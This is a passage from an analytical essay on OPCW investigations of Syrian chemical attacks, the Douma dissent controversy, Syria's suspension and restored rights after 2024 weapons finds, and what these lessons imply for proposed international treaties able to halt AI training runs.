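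Placing the cylinders by hand would also have been difficult. Each weighed almost 300 kilograms with its frame, and people would have had to carry them up several flights of stairs in two buildings, under bombardment and without anyone recording it. The cylinder on the terrace bore the imprint of a metal mesh lying beside it, its valve had snapped off, and the steel bars in the concrete bent inwards. The experts found no sign that an explosion had made either hole. The tallest building beside the bedroom rose roughly 16 metres above its roof. In another test, replica cylinders dropped from that height did not break through a similar roof.

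The team judged manual placement "highly unlikely", which seems right, but outsiders cannot check all of its work. It relied on almost 80,000 computer simulations to model drops from a helicopter, and the three expert reports behind the mission's 2019 findings remain unpublished. Someone had also turned the terrace cylinder and removed most of its frame before inspectors arrived. Syria told the OPCW in 2018 that it had stored both cylinders in a "secure location", then reported in July 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them.

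### The chlorine traces

In June 2018, while the Douma mission was still writing its interim report, Whelan, a chemist on the mission, emailed management to protest that an edited draft misrepresented the chemical evidence. WikiLeaks published the email in November 2019. In it, Whelan said the draft described the levels of chlorinated chemicals as high, although most were in the parts-per-billion range, some as low as one or two. He also objected that the draft singled out chlorine gas, although other substances, including household bleach, might have left the same traces, and that it treated the cylinders as the likely source without enough evidence.

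None of these claims appeared in the interim report that the OPCW published in July. Some of Whelan's caution even remained in the final report of 2019, where the mission called the cylinders only a "possible" source. The remaining dispute was about whether the mission could infer chlorine gas in particular from evidence of reactive chlorine in general.

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so chemists look for the compounds it leaves behind. Laboratories found two of them, bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol, in wood from both sites. Neither proves that chlorine gas was present, because hydrogen chloride can also produce bornyl chloride and bleach can also produce trichlorophenol. The mission argued that the gas would account for both compounds, and noted that it had seen no bleach stains at either site.

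The attribution team strengthened this argument with the pattern of the traces. One laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to concentrated chlorine to measure how much more trichlorophenol they could form. The amount rose only fivefold in some pieces, which meant they had already reacted heavily, and a hundredfold in others. The heavily exposed wood in the apartment block came from floor level and the less exposed wood from about two metres up, as expected of a gas 2.5 times as heavy as air. Laboratories also found the most heavily chlorinated compounds near the cylinder, weaker traces across the street, and none in a control sample taken 20 metres from the entrance.

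This is a good answer to Whelan's point about low levels, because a small amount of a compound may still be a large share of what the material could have produced. It also answers the point about bleach well, because a hoaxer would have had to treat the wood with acid and bleach in separate steps, soak other objects in different strengths of bleach, and guess which ones inspectors would sample. But the team did not give the measured concentrations in its discussion of the chemistry, so readers have to trust its account of the pattern.

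The team's argument about another compound, tetrachlorophenol, is weaker than it looks. The team treated the compound as a sign of very concentrated chlorine gas, and ruled out pesticides as the source because it found no trace of the pesticide that usually contains tetrachlorophenol. But the mission's 2019 report also lists the compound in concrete dust from a tunnel leading to the hospital, where there was no cylinder, and the team did not mention that sample in its chemical analysis. If the compound could form or collect in the tunnel for some other reason, it is weaker evidence of chlorine gas elsewhere. At the apartment block, the compound turned up only in a sample that a third party had collected. These problems do not affect the evidence from the wood, which does not depend on tetrachlorophenol.

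Chemical evidence, however good, could not have settled who was responsible. Russia told the UN in 2019 that it did not contest that the cylinders might have contained chlorine gas. The most serious alternative explanation was therefore that someone had carried real chlorine cylinders into the buildings and released the gas. The team's chemist had tested a different hoax, one using empty cylinders and bleach.

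The condition of the terrace cylinder is the best evidence that the attack was not staged with real chlorine. A video from about an hour after the attack shows a white coating on the cylinder that had gone by the next day. The team interpreted this as frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly and chills the metal. The broken valve and the heavy traces underneath also suggest that the gas escaped quickly at that spot. To stage this, someone would have had to snap the valve off a full cylinder on the roof, at the risk of being killed by the gas.

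### The toxicologists and the dead

WikiLeaks also published the minutes of a June 2018 meeting where toxicologists told OPCW staff that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. Many of the dead had foam around the mouth and seemed to have collapsed quickly, close to one another, although chlorine's strong smell usually drives people away. Whelan complained that management had cut a discussion of this mismatch from the draft.

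In 2019 the mission wrote that, without autopsies or samples from the bodies, it could not "precisely link" the symptoms to a specific chemical. This was accurate, but it left out that specialists had told the OPCW the medical evidence pointed away from chlorine. A reader would therefore conclude that the evidence was neutral.

The attribution team gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist new to the case, who concluded that the accounts were consistent with a rapid, high-dose release of chlorine. Computer models of the building suggested why people had not escaped. Anyone on the third floor would almost certainly have been trapped within about 20 seconds of the release, and anyone on the second floor within a minute. Some residents had probably climbed from the basement towards the source, because the local advice in a chemical attack was to go up. Arias told the Security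 Council that both the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay", according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

These models answer the objection that chlorine could not have killed so many people so fast. They do not independently prove that it did, because the modellers assumed that the cylinder had released chlorine into the building. The team acknowledged that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine. It also saw pinpoint pupils, which are typical of nerve agents, in videos and photographs, and did not explain how chlorine would have caused them. Laboratories found no nerve agent in survivors' blood plasma or in the environmental samples, but nobody tested the dead.

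The secretariat considered exhuming the bodies. Syria replied on 4 May 2018 with a list of conditions, and the secretariat dropped the idea because of the time that had passed since the attack. Tissue samples might have settled the dispute between the toxicologists.

Syria and Russia had also suggested that the victims had died elsewhere. The team replied that witnesses reported no wounds and videos showed none, and that the stiffness of the bodies in the early hours of 8 April meant these people had died at most 9 to 16 hours before. The lack of wounds is good evidence that they were not victims of the bombing. The stiffness rules out deaths before 7 April but not deaths earlier that day.

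### Edited drafts and a new "core team"

The inspectors' other complaints were about who controlled the text. A June 2018 draft, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), presented the mission's "findings and conclusions". The interim report published in July gave only "an update" on the mission's work. Management had therefore backed away from the conclusions that Whelan disputed. But by publishing so little, it also kept the inspectors' doubts about the symptoms and the cylinders out of public view.

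Henderson later said that in July 2018 management had given the rest of the work to a "core team" that left out almost everyone who had been to Douma. The dissenters said the team was mostly staff who had worked in a neighbouring country, where the other half of the mission had interviewed witnesses.

The OPCW answered that both men had only partial information. Whelan's contract ended in August 2018, and the mission did most of its analysis after that. It consulted outside engineers and received a second set of laboratory results in February 2019. This is a fair reason to prefer the later work to the opinions of two people who had not seen all of it. But it does not explain why management excluded inspectors who had examined the sites and were still employed, or why nobody gave Henderson a written reply to his calculations.

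### The inquiry of February 2020

After Henderson's assessment leaked, Arias ordered an inquiry into possible breaches of confidentiality. He presented the results on 6 February 2020. The investigators concluded that the two men, whom they called Inspector A and Inspector B, had broken their duty to protect confidential information.

They also played down both men's part in the investigation. They said Henderson was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission, but had given it minor support while working at the OPCW's command post in Damascus, and had written his assessment without authorisation. They said Whelan was a member but had stayed at the command post and never gone into Douma. Henderson disputed their account of his role and insisted that he had been part of the Douma team.

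Arias went beyond what the inquiry could support when he told member states that the two were not whistle-blowers and that their conclusions were wrong. The investigators had been looking into leaks. They had not checked Henderson's simulations, assessed the toxicologists' opinion, or decided whether management had edited the draft fairly or picked the core team for good reasons. A breach of confidentiality does not show that an engineering analysis is wrong. The attribution team checked the engineering almost three years later, and it devoted several pages to an assessment that Arias had dismissed as a personal document.

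### Russia, Syria and the outside critics

Russia brought the dispute to the Security Council in January 2020, at an informal meeting where Henderson told members by video that the final report contradicted what the team in Douma had understood. In October Russia invited José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, to brief the Council in support of the dissenters. The United States, Britain, France and three other members voted down the invitation, so Russia's ambassador read out Bustani's statement. Refusing to hear Bustani was a mistake, because it kept nothing from the public and made the Western members look afraid of what he would say.

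Russia and Syria had argued for years that the attack was staged, but neither provided evidence when investigators offered to test that claim. In January 2022 the OPCW's secretariat asked Russia for any concrete evidence about who had carried out the attack. Russia sent none and replied that the 2018 decision on attribution exceeded the organisation's powers. Syria did not answer a similar request.

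In February 2023 Santiago Oñate, the head of the attribution team, presented the Douma report to the Council. He stressed that his presentation did not replace or modify the written findings (*Statement by the Head of the IIT*, 2023). One delegation refused to ask him questions and urged others to do the same, while France defended the report as serious and detailed (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2023). Arias told members that the evidence had refuted every other scenario. That was a stronger claim than his own team's finding that manual placement was "highly unlikely".

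The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a separate critique from outside government, accuses the mission of ignoring every competing explanation, failing to explain why it interviewed new witnesses six months after the attack, and merging all the testimony into one account without examining the discrepancies. The first charge is too broad, because the mission did consider bleach and several other chemicals, but it is more accurate about the cylinders. In its main discussion of them, the mission asked whether a falling cylinder could have caused the damage but did not weigh that against the possibility that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. The complaint about merging testimony is also reasonable, since readers need to know where witnesses disagreed to judge how far to trust their accounts.

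The 2023 report did not satisfy these critics. In *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, Robinson calls it another attempt at a cover-up and refers readers to a longer review by the Berlin Group 21, a group of critics that includes Bustani. That is a much more serious charge than scientific error, and the report's content counts against it, because the attribution team set out Henderson's main arguments and explained why it rejected them. The secretariat's conduct in 2018 and 2019 gave the charge more support, because it had withheld both Henderson's assessment and the toxicologists' opinion.

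### What the lack of a channel cost

Governments that disputed the science could do so formally. Syria sent technical comments on the final report in March 2019, Russia sent its own in April, and the OPCW (2019) had published written replies to both by 21 May. Henderson and Whelan, who had worked on the case, had no comparable right to a published answer. In a leaked email from February 2019, a senior official told staff to take Henderson's assessment out of the document registry and remove all traces of it.

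An open procedure would probably not have changed the finding. The evidence for chlorine gas is strong, and the evidence that the cylinders fell from the air is good but less complete. But the OPCW could have answered Henderson's objections in early 2019. Instead they reached the public through leaks, without a reply, and the OPCW published its detailed rebuttal only in January 2023. By then the cylinders no longer existed, so neither side could propose a new measurement that might have persuaded the other.

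The secretariat could have let any inspector who worked on a case attach a signed technical objection to the report, and required the lead investigators to answer it in the same document. The toxicologists' opinion would have belonged there too. Confidential details could have gone into an annex for member states, as the OPCW already does with sensitive evidence.

A published reply would at least have let other governments compare Henderson's calculations with the secretariat's before deciding whom to believe. The best argument against publishing is that Russia would have quoted any official dissent as proof that the OPCW was divided, but secrecy did not prevent this, since Russia quoted the leaks. There is also a real risk that governments would press inspectors from their own countries to write objections.

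## What did OPCW members do with the findings, before and after Assad's fall?

The OPCW's members penalised Syria over Ltamenah, not Douma. In April 2020 the attribution team reported that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town. Just over a year later, the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights, the OPCW's first such penalty. President Bashar al-Assad's government rejected the findings until he fled in December 2024. The new authorities opened the country to inspectors, who found chemical bombs of a type that Syria claimed to have got rid of by 2013.

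### A deadline with the next step agreed in advance

In July 2020 France introduced a draft decision in the Executive Council on behalf of about 40 states. As *The Trench*, a blog on chemical and biological weapons, explained in *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the draft gave Syria 90 days to complete three tasks:

1. Declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah.
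2. Declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin, its ingredients, and any chlorine not meant for peaceful purposes.
3. Resolve every open question about the declaration of its weapons programme that it had made on joining the Convention.

The Council adopted the decision by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, SpaceWar reported. The 29 votes were one more than the Council's two-thirds rule required.

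The OPCW's Council avoided the need for a second vote by agreeing in advance to recommend that the Conference act against Syria at its next session if Syria had not completed the tasks. The Director-General would report within 100 days on whether it had. Unlike the IAEA's board when it warned Iran in November 2003, the Council set a date and asked the Director-General only whether the tasks were complete, so he did not have to judge how serious the violation was.

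Syria later complained that the terms made compliance impossible. The complaint was fair about the first task, which Syria could complete only by admitting to attacks it denied. It was less fair about the third, because the secretariat had been raising those questions since 2014, and Syria could have answered them without accepting the attribution team's report.

The Council also ordered inspections twice a year at the airbases named in the report. In May 2026 the secretariat was still waiting for conditions safe enough to carry them out.

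### What Syria lost

Fernando Arias, then Director-General, reported on 14 October 2020 that Syria had completed none of the tasks. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted on a proposal from 46 states to suspend some of Syria's rights. Jakob's *Allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Of the states that voted yes or no, 85% were in favour, up from 77% for the 2018 decision on attribution. The proposal passed because abstentions again did not count. If they had, it would have needed 91 votes.

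Syria lost the right to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body or their subsidiary bodies. It remained a member, with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents. The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021) called the penalty "largely symbolic". This was true in practice, since Syria's vote had not stopped the Conference from acting against it in 2018 or 2021.

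The penalty did not make Syria more cooperative either. For the rest of 2021, it delayed talks with the inspectors who were checking its declaration, and it refused one of them a visa. That November, it offered to continue the talks if the OPCW replaced that inspector. The secretariat answered that a state cannot choose who inspects it.

In the suspension decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), OPCW members went further than the attribution team had. They first condemned the three attacks "as reported" by the team and kept the team's standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". Two paragraphs later, they treated the attacks as established and inferred that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. The inference is strong for sarin, which has no ordinary use, but weaker for chlorine, because a government can obtain an industrial cylinder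 without keeping a secret stockpile.

The decision's operative paragraphs refer to "situations which contravene the provisions of the Convention" and do not contain the word "non-compliance", over which the IAEA's board had argued for almost two years. Jakob nevertheless reads the decision as a formal statement of non-compliance. The penalty supports that reading, because the Conference imposed it under the article for states that fail to correct a compliance problem.

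### Why the Security Council added nothing

The OPCW's members had copies of both decisions sent to the Security Council, but they did not ask it to impose sanctions. A request would almost certainly have failed. In early 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria, and Russia did not accept that the attribution team was legitimate. According to Jakob, the Council's members were divided in April 2021 along much the same lines as the OPCW's.

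The Council kept discussing the subject without acting on it. According to the United Nations' record of one meeting in 2024, France's representative said members had gathered "once again, to note the lack of real progress", while Russia's representative wanted the Council to take up more relevant topics.

The OPCW's members could do a little more by themselves. In November 2023 the Conference adopted a proposal from 48 countries for collective measures against Syria, including limits on chemical transfers to the country (OPCW, 2023). No state could veto these measures, but their effect depended on the governments that controlled the exports.

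### The doubt about Syria's declared stockpile

A separate group of OPCW inspectors, the Declaration Assessment Team, had doubted Syria's honesty since 2014. Every state that joins the Convention must declare all its chemical weapons and the places where it made them, and the team's job was to find out whether Syria had left anything out. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014.

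By the end of 2021 the team had raised 24 issues and resolved four. One arose because inspectors found signs of a nerve agent at a site that Syria said it had never used to produce chemical weapons. Another arose because samples they took from large storage containers in 2020 contained an undiluted chemical warfare agent that Syria had not declared. Syria amended its declaration several times, but denied that it still had chemical weapons and complained of unfair treatment.

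Month after month, the secretariat reported that Syria's declaration "cannot be considered as accurate and complete". It warned of large quantities of "potentially" undeclared agents and munitions, but did not claim to have proved that Syria was hiding an arsenal. Some of the gaps might in principle have come from poor records or from weapons lost in the war. This cautious wording made the conclusion easy to defend, but Syria could also tolerate it easily, because it could answer each question with another partial amendment. The list of issues grew to 26, of which only seven had been closed by May 2026.

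### What the new authorities opened

Arias visited Damascus on 8 February 2025. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, an analysis published by the Syrian Network for Human Rights, that the new authorities told Arias they recognised all the OPCW's mandates, including the attribution team's. OPCW teams began visiting sites in March.

In *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, the OPCW's monthly report from May 2026, Arias said that Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons and that the secretariat had information about more than 100 others it might have to search. Its teams had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and received 37 boxes of documents. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

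In early May 2026, a team went to several undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told The National (2026) that the searchers had found more than 70 bombs and rockets, along with raw ingredients for sarin.

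In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities, empty chemical munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August, OPCW inspectors checked the inventory against the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 3 September. It was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of chemical munitions from Syria.

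The search is far from finished. Early in November, a team identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency's report on a speech by the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Israel bombed some of Syria's remaining chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, which probably destroyed evidence along with the weapons. Katoub does not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

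### What the discoveries confirm

The discoveries show that the assessment team was right that Syria's declaration was incomplete. It left out weapons as well as paperwork. The discoveries do not yet show how large the hidden programme was. The declared munitions were empty, and the OPCW has not yet accounted for the large quantities of agent it feared were missing.

The bombs also contradict the Assad government's claim that it had disposed of its last M4000, the type of sarin bomb used at Ltamenah, by November 2013. The United States told the Security Council in September that the munitions due for destruction were empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets. Syria's supposed lack of M4000s by 2017 is therefore no longer a reason to doubt the Ltamenah finding.

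For individual attacks, the value of the discoveries depends on the weapon:

| Attack | Weapon | What the munitions found in May 2026 add |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | Rockets with sarin | Rockets of the same type were still in Syria. The attribution team has no mandate to examine this attack. |
| Ltamenah, 24 and 30 March 2017 | M4000 bombs with sarin | Syria had not disposed of all its M4000s |
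| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Sarin, most likely in an aerial bomb | Support for the view that Syria still had suitable bombs |
| Ltamenah hospital, Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita, 2016–2018 | Chlorine cylinders | No direct evidence |
| Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State shells with sulphur mustard | No direct evidence |

Even for Ltamenah, a bomb in a depot cannot show who dropped another bomb nine years earlier, but it makes the team's account more likely by showing that Syria kept the means to carry out the attack. Comparing the chemicals would be a better test. If the newly declared nerve agent ingredient is one of those the team traced at Ltamenah, laboratories could check whether the impurities match.

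The undeclared bombs also make it slightly harder to dismiss the possibility that an armed group used an M4000. If Syria kept these bombs at secret sites, outsiders cannot be sure that the army never lost one. But the group would still have needed an aircraft to drop it.

The new government's willingness to blame Assad is weak evidence by itself, because his opponents now hold the archives and have an obvious interest in documents that incriminate him. It therefore matters that the OPCW analyses the originals or reliable copies of whole files, including those that do not fit its conclusions. The authorities do seem to have handed over some unhelpful material, since the flight records for Kafr Zeita do not show the expected helicopter flight. The attribution team also reported that it had found nothing concrete to support the old government's account of that attack, even after Syria gave it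 full access (OPCW, 2026).

### Rights restored before the tasks were complete

In 2021 the Conference had promised to restore Syria's rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three tasks from 2020. By that test, Syria would still be suspended. Arias reported in May 2026 that it had completed none of them. Even after Syria amended its declaration in June, 19 issues remained open.

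In November 2025 the members changed the test for restoring Syria's rights when the Conference authorised the Executive Council to restore them "taking into account any progress made". The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this did not set a precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, six years to the day after it had set the tasks. Qatar proposed the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it. On the same day, the Council approved agreements for inspecting the two storage sites and a plan to verify the destruction of the empty munitions.

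There was a good case for restoring Syria's rights early. The OPCW had suspended them to make Syria cooperate, and it was now cooperating. The third task might take many years, and if Katoub is right about the records, Syria may never finish it. Keeping the original condition would have punished a new government for gaps its predecessor had left. The Convention is also more flexible than the 2021 decision, because it provides for suspension until a state "undertakes the necessary action" to conform with its obligations.

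The drawback is that the members replaced a factual condition with a political judgement. "Any progress" sets no minimum, and another suspended state could ask for the same treatment despite the sentence about precedent. In Syria's case, the OPCW kept some protection against this by continuing its inspections and not declaring the file closed. Abdulghany points out that the decision did not affect individuals' criminal responsibility.

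### Have the opponents changed their position?

Russia has changed its tone towards Damascus but remains critical of the OPCW. In September 2026 its representative praised the new government's cooperation and welcomed the restoration of Syria's rights. He also said that Russia still had "reasonable doubts" about blaming the old government for the discoveries, and that the secretariat had no legitimate power to attribute responsibility. In another statement three months earlier, Russia had urged those celebrating the finds to "cool their ardour", according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

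Russia's best argument, which its ambassador made in June 2025, is that nobody could vouch for new samples or documents from Syria's sites, because armed groups had held much of the country during the war and air strikes had damaged many of the sites (Nebenzia, in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*). The secretariat has had a custody problem under the new government too. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation.

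Poor custody can explain missing or contaminated evidence, but not why dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including bombs Syria had designed to carry sarin, were still in the country. Anyone planting them would first have had to get them from the Syrian programme, which would itself show that Syria's declaration was false.

In September Russia also cited a Fact-Finding Mission report on Marea as evidence of the Islamic State group's technical skills. Russia was willing to rely on the secretariat's work when it implicated someone other than Assad. But Islamic State's artillery shells with homemade mustard agent have little in common with a sarin bomb dropped from an aircraft.

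China has mainly asked for the case to end. In June 2026 its representative said that members should close it "swiftly" so that Syria could spend its resources on reconstruction. In September both China and Russia commended Syria's progress in destroying the weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). The consensus in July does not mean that the former opponents accepted the attribution reports, since a government could support restoring Syria's rights even if it had always rejected the findings.

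### From findings to trials

It is unclear whether any prosecution has used the attribution team's evidence. The team passes it to the UN body that prepares files for criminal trials, so a prosecutor could receive it without the OPCW announcing it.

By September 2026, Syria's own courts had apparently not yet held a hearing on the use of chemical weapons. Syria's UN ambassador said that month that the country was preparing its first. A Damascus court had delivered a verdict on eight senior Assad government officials on 11 August. Human Rights Watch (2026) considered such trials crucial but questioned whether Syria's legal system could deliver independent and impartial justice. Syria is also investigating suspects in connection with the chemical programme. Katoub said several had been major generals and at least four were on European, British or American sanctions lists.

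A court would need more evidence than the team has published, especially of who ordered the attacks. The newly recovered documents may help if they include orders or records of who received the weapons.

Destroying the weapons can also deprive prosecutors of evidence. In October 2025 the Executive Council allowed faster destruction on site in exceptional cases, because moving old munitions can be dangerous and someone might steal them. Russia objected that this set a dangerous precedent. The secretariat says destruction plans must preserve evidence of chemical weapons use, and Abdulghany wants inspectors to document each site and keep samples under a secure chain of custody before anything is destroyed. The 42 bombs no longer exist, so any court comparing them with the fragments from Ltamenah will depend on the records and samples that inspectors kept.

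## How much of this carries over to a body that could halt AI training?

At the IAEA and the OPCW, a staff finding has no formal consequence until governments vote on it. Three proposals for AI would let a technical body halt a training run without a vote. They differ most in who could cancel the halt.

### What the technical bodies could decide

Scholefield and colleagues leave the whole judgement to national AI safety institutes but do not say what happens if the institutes disagree. If one institute's judgement were enough, a Chinese institute could stop an American company's work. If all of them had to agree, each could protect its own country's companies.

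Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a much more detailed text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They released the draft in November 2025 and have since revised it. In the revised text, the United States and China lead a coalition of states. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General does the monitoring, and an Executive Council supervises the body.

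Most of the halt in this agreement would not depend on anyone's judgement of a particular model. States would ban all new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the computation behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission, and smaller ones would not. Within these rules, the Technical Body could:

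- order a pause in a permitted run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors"
- refuse a run if its staff do not get enough access to the training data
- change the computing limits or the scope of banned research immediately, for thirty days, where waiting would be dangerous
- require owners to switch off AI chips if it cannot verify what the chips are doing.

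Any member of the Executive Council can veto a Technical Body decision, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. The draft makes no exception for pause orders, so the American government could cancel an order against an American company. An emergency change to the limits would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Inspectors from both countries must also approve each monitored run in writing before it starts. Each government could therefore block the other's runs before they start, but could not keep a run paused once it was under way.

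The Director-General would have a little more protection. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council acts by unanimous consensus, so one government could not dismiss a Director-General on its own, though it could block a second four-year term.

The third proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It shares much of its wording with the MIRI draft but has a different structure, with organs modelled on the OPCW's and voting rules on the IAEA's. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. It would decide most questions by majority, and no member would have a veto.

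Article IV of the book's draft lets the ISIA, the new international agency, order a pause, but doesn't specify which of its organs would issue the order. Presumably the technical staff would, since they monitor the training. Governments could appeal if the agency took too long to review a planned run, but the article provides no appeal against a pause.

The drafts also differ on whether training can start without explicit approval. The book's draft allows a run to go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. The MIRI draft requires the inspectors' written approval before any run starts. If staff were too overworked or divided to reply, training would therefore go ahead under the book's draft but not under the MIRI draft.

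The table places the three proposals on the four-step path from evidence to consequence.

| Step | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Safety institutes and other public bodies | Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Agency staff |
| Finding | Safety institutes | Technical Body | Agency, presumably its staff |
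| Determination | Safety institutes | Technical Body | Agency, presumably its staff |
| Consequence | States pause the work | States pause the work | States pause the work |
| Who can overrule a pause | Nobody named | The United States or China, acting alone | Probably a majority of the council |

All three merge the second and third steps, which the IAEA keeps separate. The MIRI draft then gives governments a role again through the veto. This reverses the OPCW's move in 2018, when supporters of attribution took the task to a body without a veto. According to the notes to the book's draft, drafters might accept a veto because states may be unwilling to give an international organisation so much authority, or may doubt that it can stay independent of its strongest members. Scher and colleagues add that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China. They are probably right,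 but as a result the Technical Body would have the least power over the two countries that do most frontier AI development.

### What AI researchers have taken from the two agencies

The case for a nuclear comparison rests largely on hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regulators. Belfield points out that large training runs need huge, visible data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that the main nuclear export-control group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. AI might therefore be easier to monitor than nuclear material. Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made the large data centres unnecessary.

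His argument is about gathering evidence. Wasil and colleagues look at enforcement and conclude that both agencies depend on the Security Council for it, which can lead to deadlock. In their account, the exposure of Iran's programme in 2002 leads to inspections, a finding of violation and a report to the Council. They leave out the two years in which the IAEA's board avoided the word "non-compliance", and they don't describe how investigators established who had used chemical weapons in Syria. A treaty designer who relied on their summary would work on enforcement and might miss that a finding can stall long before it reaches the Council.

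Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, treat the agencies mainly as models of verification. They propose a "pause button" consisting of chip limits, tracking and licensing, and they admit that both agencies struggle against powerful or uncooperative states. But they wrongly credit IAEA monitoring with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities. An opposition group exposed Natanz and Western intelligence services discovered Fordow, and inspectors then established what Iran had done. The mistake matters for AI because it makes monitoring seem less dependent on outside information than it was.

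Drafters sometimes borrow a procedure but reverse the part that made it strong. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues models its "challenge inspections", short-notice visits to suspected sites, on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues explain that an inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. In the MIRI draft, the inspection needs the consent of every council member, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, a power that the OPCW's secretariat refused Syria in 2021.

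#### The bombing of Iran as a precedent

The MIRI draft authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone who is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. They should be a last resort, and the acting state must publish its reasons, but it can act on "credible evidence" without a prior decision by the council. The council reviews the action afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, an attacking state with a seat on it could apparently block any ruling against itself.

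Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 as a precedent. They do not mention that the strikes stopped the inspections and left the IAEA unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. They also do not discuss the accusation that the IAEA board's finding provided a pretext for the attack. That finding did not authorise force, but under the MIRI draft a similar finding could be the evidence that makes an attack lawful.

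The prospect of military strikes would affect what states are willing to declare. Both drafts require states to register the location of every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says concentrated sites have the advantage of being easier to strike, and gives Natanz and Fordow as examples. A government that reads this could conclude that the register is also a list of targets. Iran has had the same reason since 2025 not to say where its remaining uranium is.

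### Five differences

#### A past breach and a forecast

Iran had already failed to report its uranium when inspectors arrived, whereas a safety institute would have to judge what a model might do if its training continued. Later evidence can support a finding about the past, as the bombs found in Syria in 2026 did for the Ltamenah report. A forecast of danger is harder to confirm because a successful halt prevents the danger from appearing, so critics could always claim that nothing would have happened without the halt.

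The nearest equivalent at the IAEA is paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, which lets the board report a state when the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons. The MIRI draft applies the same idea to chips. If the Technical Body cannot confirm that chips are not being used for banned training, their owner must switch them off. Inspectors only have to report honestly what they could not check, without making predictions about any model.

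A limit on computation also turns a forecast of danger into a rule. Anyone who trains above the limit has broken it, whatever the model can do. The two agencies' experience then carries over fairly well, because the violation resembles an undeclared import of uranium. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer such limits to capability tests, since testers can't look for a danger that nobody has thought of. Scher and colleagues go further and reject waiting for a warning, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear.

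But somebody has to choose the threshold at which oversight would begin. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, it ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Two of the researchers they cite think that regulators should revise such limits as often as every couple of months. Each revision would require another forecast, and governments would argue about the forecast instead. Fixed rules had the same weakness at the IAEA, where they tended not to fit the next case.

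#### Uranium and test results

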